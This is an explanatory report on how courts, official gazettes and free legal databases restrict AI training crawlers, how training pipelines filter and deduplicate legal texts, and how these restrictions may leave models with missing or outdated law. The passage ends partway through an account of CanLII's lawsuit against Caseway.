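# How blocking AI crawlers from official sources changes what models learn about law

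## How legal texts reach a language model

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a training corpus, the text on which a developer first trains them. Much of that text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers automatically copy web pages, and developers filter the copies before training. Models learn law largely this way, because many states publish their statutes, regulations and court judgments online. But some courts, official publishers and free legal databases restrict crawlers, and some have done so since long before anyone trained a language model on web pages. If these restrictions keep a country's law out of the training corpus, models may know that law poorly, and may then fail to follow it.

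### Legal texts and their publishers

Suppose a housing ministry issues a regulation that caps rental deposits at two months' rent. The text of the regulation is primary law, meaning the law itself, as are statutes and court judgments. A tenants' guide to the cap and a newspaper report about it are commentary. A model can learn from commentary that deposits are capped without learning the exceptions or when the rule starts to apply.

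The regulation will usually be on several websites. An official source is a site on which a state body publishes its own law or judgments, such as the ministry's site or the state gazette. A legal information institute, such as AustLII in Australia or CanLII in Canada, is a non-profit that republishes a country's law free of charge, but it is not an official source. Commercial publishers sell the same text with annotations, mostly to subscribers. Unofficial copies, such as the text on a law firm's client page or a PDF that a landlords' association uploaded years ago, are on sites not maintained by the state or a body it authorises. These copies may be exact, or they may be several amendments out of date with nothing on the page to show it.

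A publisher's crawler rules apply only to its own site. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a 2024 meeting of AI companies, publishers and engineers convened by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the internet's technical design. Participants pointed out that when someone copies a text to a new site, the old site's crawler rules do not go with it. A gazette that refuses crawlers therefore does not stop them from copying a regulation from a law firm's site that has republished it.

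### From web page to training corpus

A crawler finds a legal text through a link or through a sitemap, a list of pages that the site provides. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Many other training datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download them. A legal text can be missing from this archive even if nobody blocked the crawler. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive generally holds only a randomly selected part of a website. The crawler also cuts off large files, at 1 MiB (about a million characters of plain text) before March 2025 and at 5 MiB since (Common Crawl, 2025), so a long civil code published as a single file can lose its last chapters.

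Commercial laboratories mostly keep the next steps secret, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) give a detailed public account in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They extracted the main text of each archived page and discarded menus and other boilerplate. They used a blocklist to remove adult sites and kept only pages that a language classifier scored as English at 0.65 or more. This filter removes a regulation written in Danish, which goes through a different pipeline. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes that pipeline, which started from the roughly 60% of documents that failed the English test and adapted the later steps to other languages.

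Quality filters come next. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the developers of the dataset behind the Falcon models discarded about half of all documents for not being in English and 24% of the remainder for poor quality. The filters rely on crude signs such as repetition, length and punctuation, which may work poorly on legal texts. C4, an early and still popular corpus, keeps only lines that end in a terminal punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule alone removed around 30% of all tokens (words or parts of words) from a 2019 crawl of general web text. Judging by how statutes are laid out, it would also remove section headings and list items ending in a semicolon, which make up most of the text in some parts of a statute. The team judged filters by training small models on the filtered text and comparing their scores on eight general benchmarks,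 so it could easily have missed damage to legal texts.

The web also holds many copies of the same text, and deduplication removes most of them. Penedo and colleagues computed 112 numerical fingerprints from each document's five-word sequences and divided the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight. They treated two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints matched in at least one group. If two documents share a fraction s of their five-word sequences, the probability that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when they share half, 77% when they share three quarters, and practically 100% when they share 95%. The procedure keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates.

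Deduplication can therefore remove the current version of a law and keep an outdated one. An amendment that lowers the deposit cap from two months' rent to one changes only a few words in a long regulation, so the old and new versions are almost certain to count as duplicates. If a crawl contains the current text from the gazette and the outdated one from the landlords' association, which one stays is a matter of chance. The FineWeb team reduced this effect by deduplicating each of its 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately, which gives the current version a new chance of being kept each time.

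The finished dataset came to 15 trillion tokens. Training on such a dataset adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it can predict each token from those before it. The regulation's few thousand tokens shift these numbers slightly, and the model contains no separate entry for the regulation that an engineer could correct when the ministry changes the cap.

### Where each restriction acts

A publisher can intervene at several points along this path. Robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may visit on a website, applies before the visit and works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Terms of use can be more specific, for example by permitting search but forbidding AI training, but Longpre, Mahari and colleagues observe in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that most crawlers do not follow them. A publisher can try to enforce the terms only afterwards, in court.

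Active blocking happens when a crawler requests a page, and it does not depend on the goodwill of the crawler's operator. The server recognises the crawler by its network address, its declared name or subtler traits (Liu, Luo and colleagues, *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 2025). Instead of the page, the server returns an error such as "403 Forbidden" or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant for humans).

A paywall works at the same moment, though less reliably than one might expect. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who found millions of articles from subscription news sites in Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that its crawler does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls. These statements can both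 be true because some sites send the whole article but hide it in the reader's browser, so a crawler that stores what the server sends keeps the text. A crawler cannot collect text this way from a legal database that sends nothing without a login.

A licence affects which of the collected texts a developer decides to use, but it doesn't stop crawlers from collecting them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, leave out material under noncommercial, research-only and share-alike terms.

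### Reading a robots.txt file

The ministry might put the following file at the top level of its site:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
```

The first line opens a group of rules for Googlebot, Google's search crawler. "Allow: /" allows it to visit every page on the site, since every path begins with a slash. The second group covers GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, and "Disallow: /" bars both from the entire site. The asterisk in the last group stands for every other crawler, which may copy everything except pages whose paths begin with /search/.

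*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) sets out the standard for reading such files. If two rules match the same address, the longer one applies. The ministry could therefore add "Allow: /regulations/" to the second group to give GPTBot and CCBot access again to its primary law alone. Crawlers should not rely on a stored copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so a change takes effect quickly.

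A crawler that a robots.txt file doesn't name follows the rules under the asterisk. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, has no group in this file, so it may copy the regulation. If a site's administrator wrote "Disallow: /" under the asterisk long ago to keep robots away, the file also disallows training crawlers that did not exist at the time. Rules that treat all crawlers alike are common. In the sample used in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 64.1% of robots.txt files had rules only for the asterisk.

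Under the robots.txt standard, a site's rules are "not a form of access authorization". Longpre and colleagues describe robots.txt as not legally enforceable, whereas *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes it as enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research. Active blocking can also interfere with robots.txt. If a server answers a request for the file with an error in the 400 range, including 403, the standard allows the crawler to proceed as though there were no rules. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its IP addresses may not secure an opt-out, because its crawlers can then no longer read the file.

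### Crawlers for training, search and live answers

AI companies use separately named programs to fetch web pages for different purposes, so a site can admit some and refuse others. OpenAI lists GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for the index behind ChatGPT's search feature. It also lists ChatGPT-User, a retrieval agent that fetches pages in response to a user's question so that the model can read them before answering. A ministry that wants citizens to find the current deposit rule through ChatGPT, but does not want its site in a training corpus, can admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot.

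Not all retrieval agents follow robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates each visit. In December 2025 it removed earlier wording that said the agent complied, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Anthropic lets sites block its equivalent, Claude-User. A blanket "Disallow: /" can therefore stop Claude from looking up a regulation while leaving ChatGPT able to do so.

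The distinction between crawlers' purposes is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues point out that a site owner cannot verify that text from a search crawler stays out of training. CCBot serves linguists, security researchers and AI developers, so a site that blocks it shuts out all three groups.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a new common robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse AI training. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google and Microsoft also back it. The entry is a group for the name "__usage_ai-training", followed by "Disallow: /", according to Search Engine World. Anthropic has begun to recognise it, though a group that names ClaudeBot takes priority. OpenAI will follow in the coming months, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. At Google,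 Rijo reports, the entry will also cover "grounding", in which Gemini bases an answer on outside sources, so a ministry that refuses training there also gives up some live use of its pages.

### Why a block falls first on new law

If a ministry blocks GPTBot and CCBot today, that does not remove the pages they copied last year. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, note that Common Crawl applies a site's block only when it crawls, so its archive still contains pages from sites that have since blocked it. Skrenta adds that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication, but on request it drops the addresses from later crawls and hides them in its search tools. Anthropic likewise says that blocking ClaudeBot covers a site's "future materials".

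The two-month deposit cap is therefore already in the archives, but next year's amendment, which lowers it to one month, will not enter them from the official source. If no other site supplies the new text, a model trained afterwards will learn the repealed rule and probably give it as confidently as any other rule. Any early harm from a block comes more from outdated law than from missing law. Court judgments are different because each is a new document, so the archives will keep older cases but lack recent ones.

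Some developers apply a site's current block on AI crawlers to pages collected before the block. *Apertus* (2025) removed sites that now block AI crawlers from its data, going back to crawls from 2013, and version 1.5 kept the practice. A ministry's block would then remove the old regulation along with the new one. Copies on other sites can still remain. Fan and colleagues filtered a dataset using the robots.txt files of January 2025, then searched the remaining documents for passages from *The New York Times*, one of the sites they had removed. The share of documents with a matching run of fifty words fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. Statutes seem at least as likely to survive this way, because many sites reproduce them word for word.

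### Four claims in a chain

The concern about blocked legal sources combines four claims:

1. Publishers are closing official sources of law to training crawlers.
2. The closures change the training corpus, which then holds less of a country's primary law, or older versions of it.
3. The change shows in what models know about that law.
4. The loss of knowledge affects whether models respect the law of the place where people use them.

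Blocked crawlers, missing training text, a model's failure to learn a rule, and unlawful output can each occur without the others. A gazette may refuse every training crawler, but the corpus hardly changes if a legal information institute and a dozen law firms supply the same text. If the regulation is missing from the corpus, the model may still give the right cap because it learned it from commentary. A model that never learned the cap may still keep to it by looking up the regulation before drafting a lease, while another that did learn it may draft an unlawful lease when a landlord asks for one. A model's failure to learn a law also doesn't show that a crawler was blocked. Little of that country's law may ever have been online, a quality filter may have discarded it, or Common Crawl may have sampled other pages of the site.

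## How many websites restrict AI crawlers, and whether crawlers comply

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly counted the websites that restrict AI crawlers. Most looked at news publishers or the most popular sites, and official sources of law are only a small part of what they counted. The results still give a general rate of blocking to compare court and gazette websites against. They also suggest how a corpus can change when some kinds of site block crawlers and others allow them.

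### The first wave of restrictions

Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 of the web domains behind three corpora made from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), and much later work builds on their audit. Nearly 4,000 were the domains that supply the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the team used the Internet Archive to retrieve monthly copies of the robots.txt file and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

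The study counted a token as restricted if it came from a domain that completely barred at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. Robots.txt files restricted about 1% of tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. Terms of service placed some restriction on 45–55% of all tokens.

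The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer loses, because a site that refuses only GPTBot counts in full even though CCBot can still copy it. Among C4's largest domains, the sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that barred Common Crawl held 13.3%. The lower figure is the better guide for open corpora, most of which start from Common Crawl. Liu and colleagues also estimated that the program the team behind these figures used to read robots.txt files misread about 10% of them, an error the team has since corrected.

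News sites drove much of the rise. Among the largest domains, nearly 45% of news tokens came from sites with a complete ban, up from 3% a year earlier. Government sites supplied only 0.9% of the tokens in C4 and RefinedWeb and 0.8% in Dolma, with margins of error almost as large as the estimates. The government label also covered more than government sites, since the examples given to annotators included Justia, a company that republishes American law, alongside the UK Parliament and the US securities regulator.

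Government sites make up such a small share of C4 that the overall totals cannot show how far official sources are restricted. If every government site in the corpus had barred all crawlers, the restricted share would have risen by only about one percentage point. Government sites were more common among the 2,000 largest sources (2.8%) than in the random sample (1.1%), so a few large sites may supply much of the official text. If so, one publisher's decision could greatly affect coverage of one country's law without noticeably changing the total.

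### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Longpre's team forecast that restrictions would keep growing. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in September 2025 for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. They found that 10.6% barred GPTBot from the whole site, 9.5% barred CCBot and 9.1% barred ClaudeBot. Only 6.5% barred ChatGPT-User, so some owners distinguish between training and live answers. For comparison, 4.0% barred Google's search crawler.

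Popular sites are more likely to block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited sites barred GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The rate also varied by type of site. It was above 14% for entertainment and for news and politics, 9.0% for education and 4.0% for shopping.

Narrower categories differ even more. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by the web-scraping company Zyte, covers 11,100 landing pages and reports that 64% of newspaper sites bar at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 3% of insurers. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026 and found that 3.2% blocked a training crawler and 0.5% an AI search crawler. They sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting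 most of the data, and low blocking rates are to be expected from companies that want visitors to find them.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies gives a separate rate for courts, gazettes or legal databases. The closest category in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's scheme combines government sites with political and advocacy sites, so we could infer little about gazettes even from a precise rate for that category. Rates for other types of site aren't a safe substitute. Unlike newspapers, gazettes usually have no articles to sell, but they also don't depend on visitors for income as startups do.

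Some sites later remove their restrictions. Liu and colleagues followed about 40,000 consistently popular sites and found that the share blocking an AI crawler rose sharply in late 2023 and then levelled off, falling slightly among the largest sites by October 2024. Over about fourteen months, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Some newspapers, including *Le Monde* and *The Washington Post*, now allow OpenAI's crawlers but block competitors' crawlers.

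### What the counts miss

Counts based on named crawlers leave out sites that bar all robots. Liu and colleagues deliberately excluded these sites, reasoning that a general ban doesn't show what a site's owner thinks about AI in particular. This omission is serious for legal sources, since a court's old ban on all robots also applies to GPTBot.

It is also unclear how common general bans are. Liu and colleagues found them on under 2% of the popular sites they studied, and Mehri and colleagues found none among the startups. Zyte reports that 27.2% of its landing pages "block all bots via wildcard", meaning through the rules under the asterisk. This figure is hard to reconcile with the other two, but Zyte may also have counted files whose asterisk rules close only part of a site, such as its search pages.

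Active blocking, in which a site refuses a crawler's requests, does not show up in robots.txt. To detect it, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. About 14% of the sites (1,433) served the browser normally but refused the crawlers. Only 35 of them also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Another 15% refused the researchers' automated browser under any name, so the true rate of active blocking could be higher.

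Some restrictions also fail to do what the owner presumably wanted. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files in April 2024. They found 1,583 domains, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier, that barred OpenAI's GPTBot completely but gave full access to Common Crawl's CCBot, so OpenAI could still obtain their pages from Common Crawl's archive. In 74 files the owner had written "Disallow: \*" where the standard requires "Disallow: /", and common software treats the mistaken version as permission to crawl everything. Of 98 sites whose written policies forbid AI training, 18 gave full access to all thirteen training-related crawlers the team checked.

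### How selective blocking can tilt a corpus

News is the only field in which researchers have compared which sites block AI crawlers with what ends up in a corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 news outlets to ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets barred it more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

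They then compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from strongly partisan sites rose, though it is uncertain by how much. One comparison in the paper, which classifies sites by the politics of the people who share them, shows a rise from 27.7% to 31.0% of tokens. Elsewhere, the paper reports relative increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing sites between the periods before and after 2023.

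The timing offers some evidence that blocking contributed. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with politically balanced audiences and 3.0% of sites with partisan ones barred CCBot. By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites barred GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the partisan ones, and the pattern for CCBot was similar. But the comparison of FineWeb texts starts in 2020, three years before GPTBot existed, and the mix of sites on the web or in Common Crawl's sample may have changed for other reasons. The authors do not infer causation. A stronger test would track each outlet's share of the corpus before and after that outlet began blocking crawlers.

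Heavy blocking does not always lower a corpus's overall quality. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that a model selected for educational value. Over 20% of its tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar CCBot from those same pages. Yet the share of FineWeb that meets the subset's quality threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Other educational pages apparently made up for any losses. However, this kind of score would not show that a particular statute is missing, because a page on another subject can be just as educational.

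*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap between the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and those of sites that the same rating organisation classes as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Popularity did not explain the difference between the two groups, which was clear among sites outside roughly the 10,000 most visited.

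Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested active blocking. When they requested pages under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. This means misinformation sites are less open in practice than their robots.txt files suggest, at least to this crawler. The study did not examine any training data, so it covers what crawlers may collect but not what models learn.

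Together, the two studies make it plausible that selective blocking tilts a corpus towards the sites that stay open. It is unclear whether this happens with law, because neither study tracked statutes or judgments into a corpus. Blocking crawlers from a gazette may remove less from the corpus than blocking them from a newspaper, because a law firm may well reprint a regulation word for word, while a partisan website does not reprint a newspaper's investigation that way. Judgments are probably more vulnerable to blocking than statutes, because fewer sites have reason to copy an ordinary judgment in full.

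### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

A restriction in robots.txt affects a corpus only if crawlers follow it. Liu and colleagues tested this on two of their own websites, one that barred all crawlers with an asterisk and one that listed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but did not follow it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

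The team also asked AI assistants to open the pages. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in assistants read robots.txt and stopped. But third-party apps in ChatGPT's app store used 23 outside crawlers, of which 20 never requested the file and only one both read and obeyed it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, concluded more pessimistically that bots are less likely to respect stricter rules. They analysed 40 days of visitor logs from 36 websites at their university, with traffic from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first experimental version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, the second allowed them into only one directory, and the third banned most bots from the whole site, except eight search-related ones. Average compliance was 61.8% under the first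 version, 31.4% under the second and 26.1% under the third.

That conclusion does not hold for the main training crawlers. The scores below are for five AI programs in the same experiment. For the delay, the score is the share of waits that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, it is the share of requests that the file allowed.

| Program | 30-second delay | One directory only | Total ban |
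|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63.4% | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, retrieval) | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 39.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

Under the total ban, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw. Other programs brought the average down. Automated browsers, which scrapers often use, scored 1.1%, and a group of miscellaneous bots scored 1.6%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies arises because Liu and colleagues tested a short list of AI crawlers, most of them run by large companies, while Kim and colleagues averaged over nearly every bot that arrived.

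GPTBot's poor score under the second version is harder to explain, and it matters to a publisher that wants to open only its legislation to crawlers. GPTBot may have been using an old copy of the file. The standard's limit for such copies is 24 hours, but Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. Impostors may also account for some violations, since any program can call itself GPTBot. The researchers saw signs of this for 18 bots but, for most of them, in only a handful of requests.

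Cui and colleagues report that ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot, which fetch pages for live answers, both retrieved current content from websites that barred them. ChatGPT-User also opened forbidden pages on the researchers' own server. The PerplexityBot result agrees with the log study, but the ChatGPT-User result contradicts both the log study's finding under a total ban and the assistant test by Liu and colleagues. OpenAI may have changed the program between the tests, or its behaviour may depend on how a user's request triggers the visit. All these tests predate December 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its statement that ChatGPT-User complies, so even the tests in which it complied are weak evidence of what it does now.

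Cui and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised text from restricted sites. They found that closed models had memorised 382 of 2,622 sentences and open models had memorised 93. This is weak evidence that a crawler disobeyed, although the team treats it as a sign of violations. The developer may have collected the text before the site restricted access, or found it on another site or in Common Crawl.

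A complete ban in robots.txt generally seems to keep out GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. If a gazette bars all three, their later crawls will probably lack its pages. Smaller scrapers and some programs that fetch pages for live answers are the most likely to ignore the ban.

### What pushes crawlers to comply

American law currently gives crawler operators little reason to obey robots.txt. Ziff Davis, the publisher of PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI in 2025 and argued, among other things, that ignoring robots.txt breaks the US ban on circumventing technical access controls. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in December 2025 in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, reasoning that a robots.txt file, like a "keep off the grass" sign, does not control access. The decision did not settle whether copying the articles infringed copyright. A US court could not make a copyright claim over the judgments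 on its website, because American judicial opinions are not protected by copyright.

The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in final form in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use training crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined. The commitment is meant to protect copyright holders, but it makes no exception for texts without copyright, such as the statutes of many countries. A signatory's crawler should therefore stay away from a gazette that blocks it, even if anyone may freely reuse the gazette's text.

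The prospect of such rules may also have encouraged sites to restrict crawlers. Liu and colleagues observed a second rise in restrictions after August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. An early draft of the code required signatories to respect robots.txt, so site owners had reason to think a ban would have some effect.

Crawler operators can also lose access if they become known for ignoring sites' rules. In June 2024, the press reported that Perplexity's crawler ignored robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 26 news sites went from partly to completely blocking PerplexityBot in July.

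Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of the web, can block AI crawlers whether or not they cooperate. In October 2024, about a fifth of the 10,000 most popular sites used its service. Liu and colleagues found that only 5.7% of those they could classify had turned on its option to block AI bots. In July 2025, Cloudflare moved towards blocking by default, and it now asks the owners of newly registered domains whether to allow AI crawlers. A default can affect far more sites than an optional setting because many owners never change their settings.

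For an official source, the effect depends on whether its operator uses Cloudflare and which settings it keeps. A default for new domains would not affect an old court site, but it could block crawlers from a gazette that moves to a new address. The robots.txt counts cannot show how often this happens. Mehri and colleagues found a section managed by Cloudflare in only one of the 496 startup files they could read, but a site can block crawlers through Cloudflare's network without mentioning it in robots.txt. Measuring this would require requesting pages from official sites under the crawlers' names, as Liu and colleagues did for popular sites.

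## What courts, legal databases and official publishers restrict

The web-wide counts don't report a separate rate for legal publishers, so the best evidence about them comes from their own policies and a few lawsuits. There are well-documented cases in Australia, New Zealand, England and Wales, Canada and the United States. These are all English-speaking, common-law jurisdictions, where past judgments are a source of law, and publishers elsewhere may behave differently. A written policy also doesn't prove that a site blocks crawlers, since some sites forbid AI training but still admit training crawlers.

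### AustLII's bar on all crawlers

AustLII lets anyone read its Australian cases, legislation, treaties and journal articles for free, but its usage policy bars "all spiders and other automated agents" from its case law through robots.txt. The ban applies equally to Google's search crawler and GPTBot, and the policy has no clause on AI. The ban does not cover legislation, although AustLII reserves the right to block anyone who crawls the site to republish its documents.

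AustLII wants to protect the privacy of people named in judgments and to be able to withdraw or anonymise a judgment when a court or a party asks. It must also comply with the licences under which it receives its documents.

AustLII's *Privacy Policy* leaves the decision to anonymise a judgment to courts and tribunals, which may do so, for example, because a law restricts the disclosure of old convictions. If somebody complains to AustLII about a case, its staff ask the court, which can advise them to leave the text, remove it or replace it with an anonymised version. AustLII reports that it has always followed the court's advice. But this procedure affects only the copies that AustLII controls, so if a crawler has already copied the judgment, the names remain in that copy.

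AustLII watches for robots that ignore robots.txt and blocks them from the site. It makes exceptions for some other legal websites that want to index its databases.

Neither policy is dated, but both deal mainly with indexing by search engines and other websites, which suggests that AustLII did not have training data in mind. AustLII also says, without giving figures, that its approach is the same as that of "nearly all similar organisations internationally". If that is right, most free legal databases closed their judgments to crawlers for reasons unrelated to AI.

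When a site starts blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, earlier copies of its pages stay in the archive, but an old block may have kept the pages out from the start. If AustLII's block is older than the archive and CCBot has always obeyed it, the archive has never held AustLII's judgments. Australian cases could then reach a model only through the courts' own sites or other copies.

### New Zealand's ban on AI use

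NZLII, which is part of AustLII, republishes New Zealand law. Its usage policy of 12 June 2025, on AustLII's wiki, keeps an older ban on crawling case law. It also bans anyone from using any of the collection, including cases, legislation, treaties and journal articles, to train, fine-tune or evaluate an AI system, or as input to one. The ban expressly covers retrieval, so a model may not look up a New Zealand statute on NZLII to answer a user's question. Search engines may still crawl everything except case law, but only to provide their search service.

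NZLII's ban applies even if a person obtained the text by hand and has no commercial purpose. Read literally, it forbids a tenant from pasting a tribunal's decision into ChatGPT and asking what it means. NZLII could hardly detect that, and it probably worded the ban broadly because it worried that companies would find a way around anything narrower. An organisation that wants different terms can ask for a written agreement.

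These clauses are recent. A version of the policy that AustLII's wiki dates to 10 May 2025 has much the same structure but doesn't mention AI, and it gives only the older reasons of privacy, withdrawals and licence conditions. This suggests that NZLII added the AI clauses within about a month, although the May version is in a sandbox area of the wiki and may have been a draft. The June text also adds a new reason, "the need to prevent unauthorised AI-related use of legal materials", which restates the ban without justifying it.

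According to NZLII's policy, both NZLII and AustLII block automated access for AI use across the entire collection, but AustLII's own policy has no such rule and nothing against AI training. NZLII's detailed list of forbidden uses covers only NZLII's materials, so a developer who wanted to copy Australian statutes from AustLII would find only NZLII's general statement against it.

Both institutes acknowledge that they do not own the copyright in the documents they republish, and claim it only in what they add, such as hyperlinks and alternative citations. Their control over the text of a statute therefore seems to rest mainly on technical blocking and terms of use. They tell other publishers to get documents from the original sources, which is of little use unless courts and parliaments supply their documents in bulk.

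AustLII is open to some uses of AI. In July 2026, LexisNexis, a large commercial legal publisher, announced that it would support AustLII in building AI research tools on AustLII's own collection (LexisNexis, 2026). LexisNexis did not say whether it will receive any of the data in return.

### England and Wales: free to read, licensed for analysis

The UK's National Archives publishes court judgments and tribunal decisions on its official Find Case Law service. Its *Open Justice Licence v2.0* lets anyone read, quote and republish them, even in a commercial product, but excludes "computational analysis". *When you need permission*, also from the National Archives, lists AI training on judgment datasets as an example. Developers need a separate licence for that, though applying is free.

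Search engines are not allowed to index the judgments either. The National Archives' *Terms of use* require crawlers to follow robots.txt and a "noindex" instruction that the server sends with each document. Staff may also block the network addresses of anyone who appears to be building a search index. Programs can instead get the judgments through an API, although the collection is incomplete.

The National Archives requires an extra licence to process judgments in bulk, but not to download them one at a time as needed. A retrieval agent that opens a single judgment for a user therefore seems to be permitted, though the National Archives does not address this case and robots.txt may still disallow it. NZLII forbids this use outright.

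*Find case law licenses*, an undated National Archives reply to a freedom of information request, reports that officials had granted 34 "transactional" licences, which last five years, and six research and development licences, which last one year and cover uses that officials consider high risk but compatible with the Ministry of Justice's principles. They had refused one application. Three research licences had since expired, and officials had terminated one transactional licence.

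Nearly everyone who applies for a licence therefore seems to get one. But no developer of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is among the named licensees. Most are legal publishers, legal technology companies, lawyers and universities. They include LexisNexis and BAILII, the British and Irish Legal Information Institute. The reply has only 36 entries for the 40 licences, and a few entries give no name, so it doesn't quite rule out that a general-purpose developer holds one.

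Several licensees build products on general-purpose models and supply the judgments through retrieval. David Quest KC, a barrister who holds a licence to experiment with this method, wrote that current models are limited partly "because they have not been trained on the text of judgments". His explanation is untested and may be too sweeping, because models could have learned some English judgments from other websites.

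The National Archives restricts computational analysis to protect personal data and the proper administration of justice. Licensing helps with this because staff keep a mailing list of licence holders and tell them when a court has had a judgment taken down. A company can then delete the judgment from a searchable database, but it cannot easily remove it from a model trained on it, which may be one reason the large developers have not applied for a licence. They may also think they do not need one, because the Open Justice Licence does not take away any right they already have to train on judgments under copyright exceptions.

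The National Archives lists AI training alongside text mining and statistical analysis across the collection, so its rule looks like a general restriction on bulk processing. NZLII, by contrast, wrote its 2025 clauses specifically about AI.

### CanLII and the Caseway lawsuit

The Federation of Law Societies of Canada set up CanLII in 2001 to give the public free access to Canadian law. CanLII, too, restricts automated copying in general. According to Scholars Portal's *Canadian Legal Information Institute CanLII*, a guide for library users, users need CanLII's written consent to republish its documents in a way that hides their source, to index them with a robot that robots.txt or a page's own code does not allow, or to download them in bulk, even if a company hires people to do it by hand. The terms of use, as quoted by the law firm Torkin Manes, say the aim is to balance open access with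 the interests of people involved in court proceedings, whom bulk copying could put at risk.

CanLII tried to enforce these terms in court. Caseway, a start-up that sells AI legal research by subscription, launched its Canadian assistant in September 2024. On 3 October, CanLII learned that its cases were in an open-source search engine at a network address associated with Caseway, according to Practice Source's *Canlii Takes AI Legal Research Outfit, Caseway, To Court*. CanLII sued in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in November. It alleged that Caseway had systematically copied more than 120 gigabytes of data, or 3.5 million records, and had ignored a demand to stop (So, 2026, *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*).

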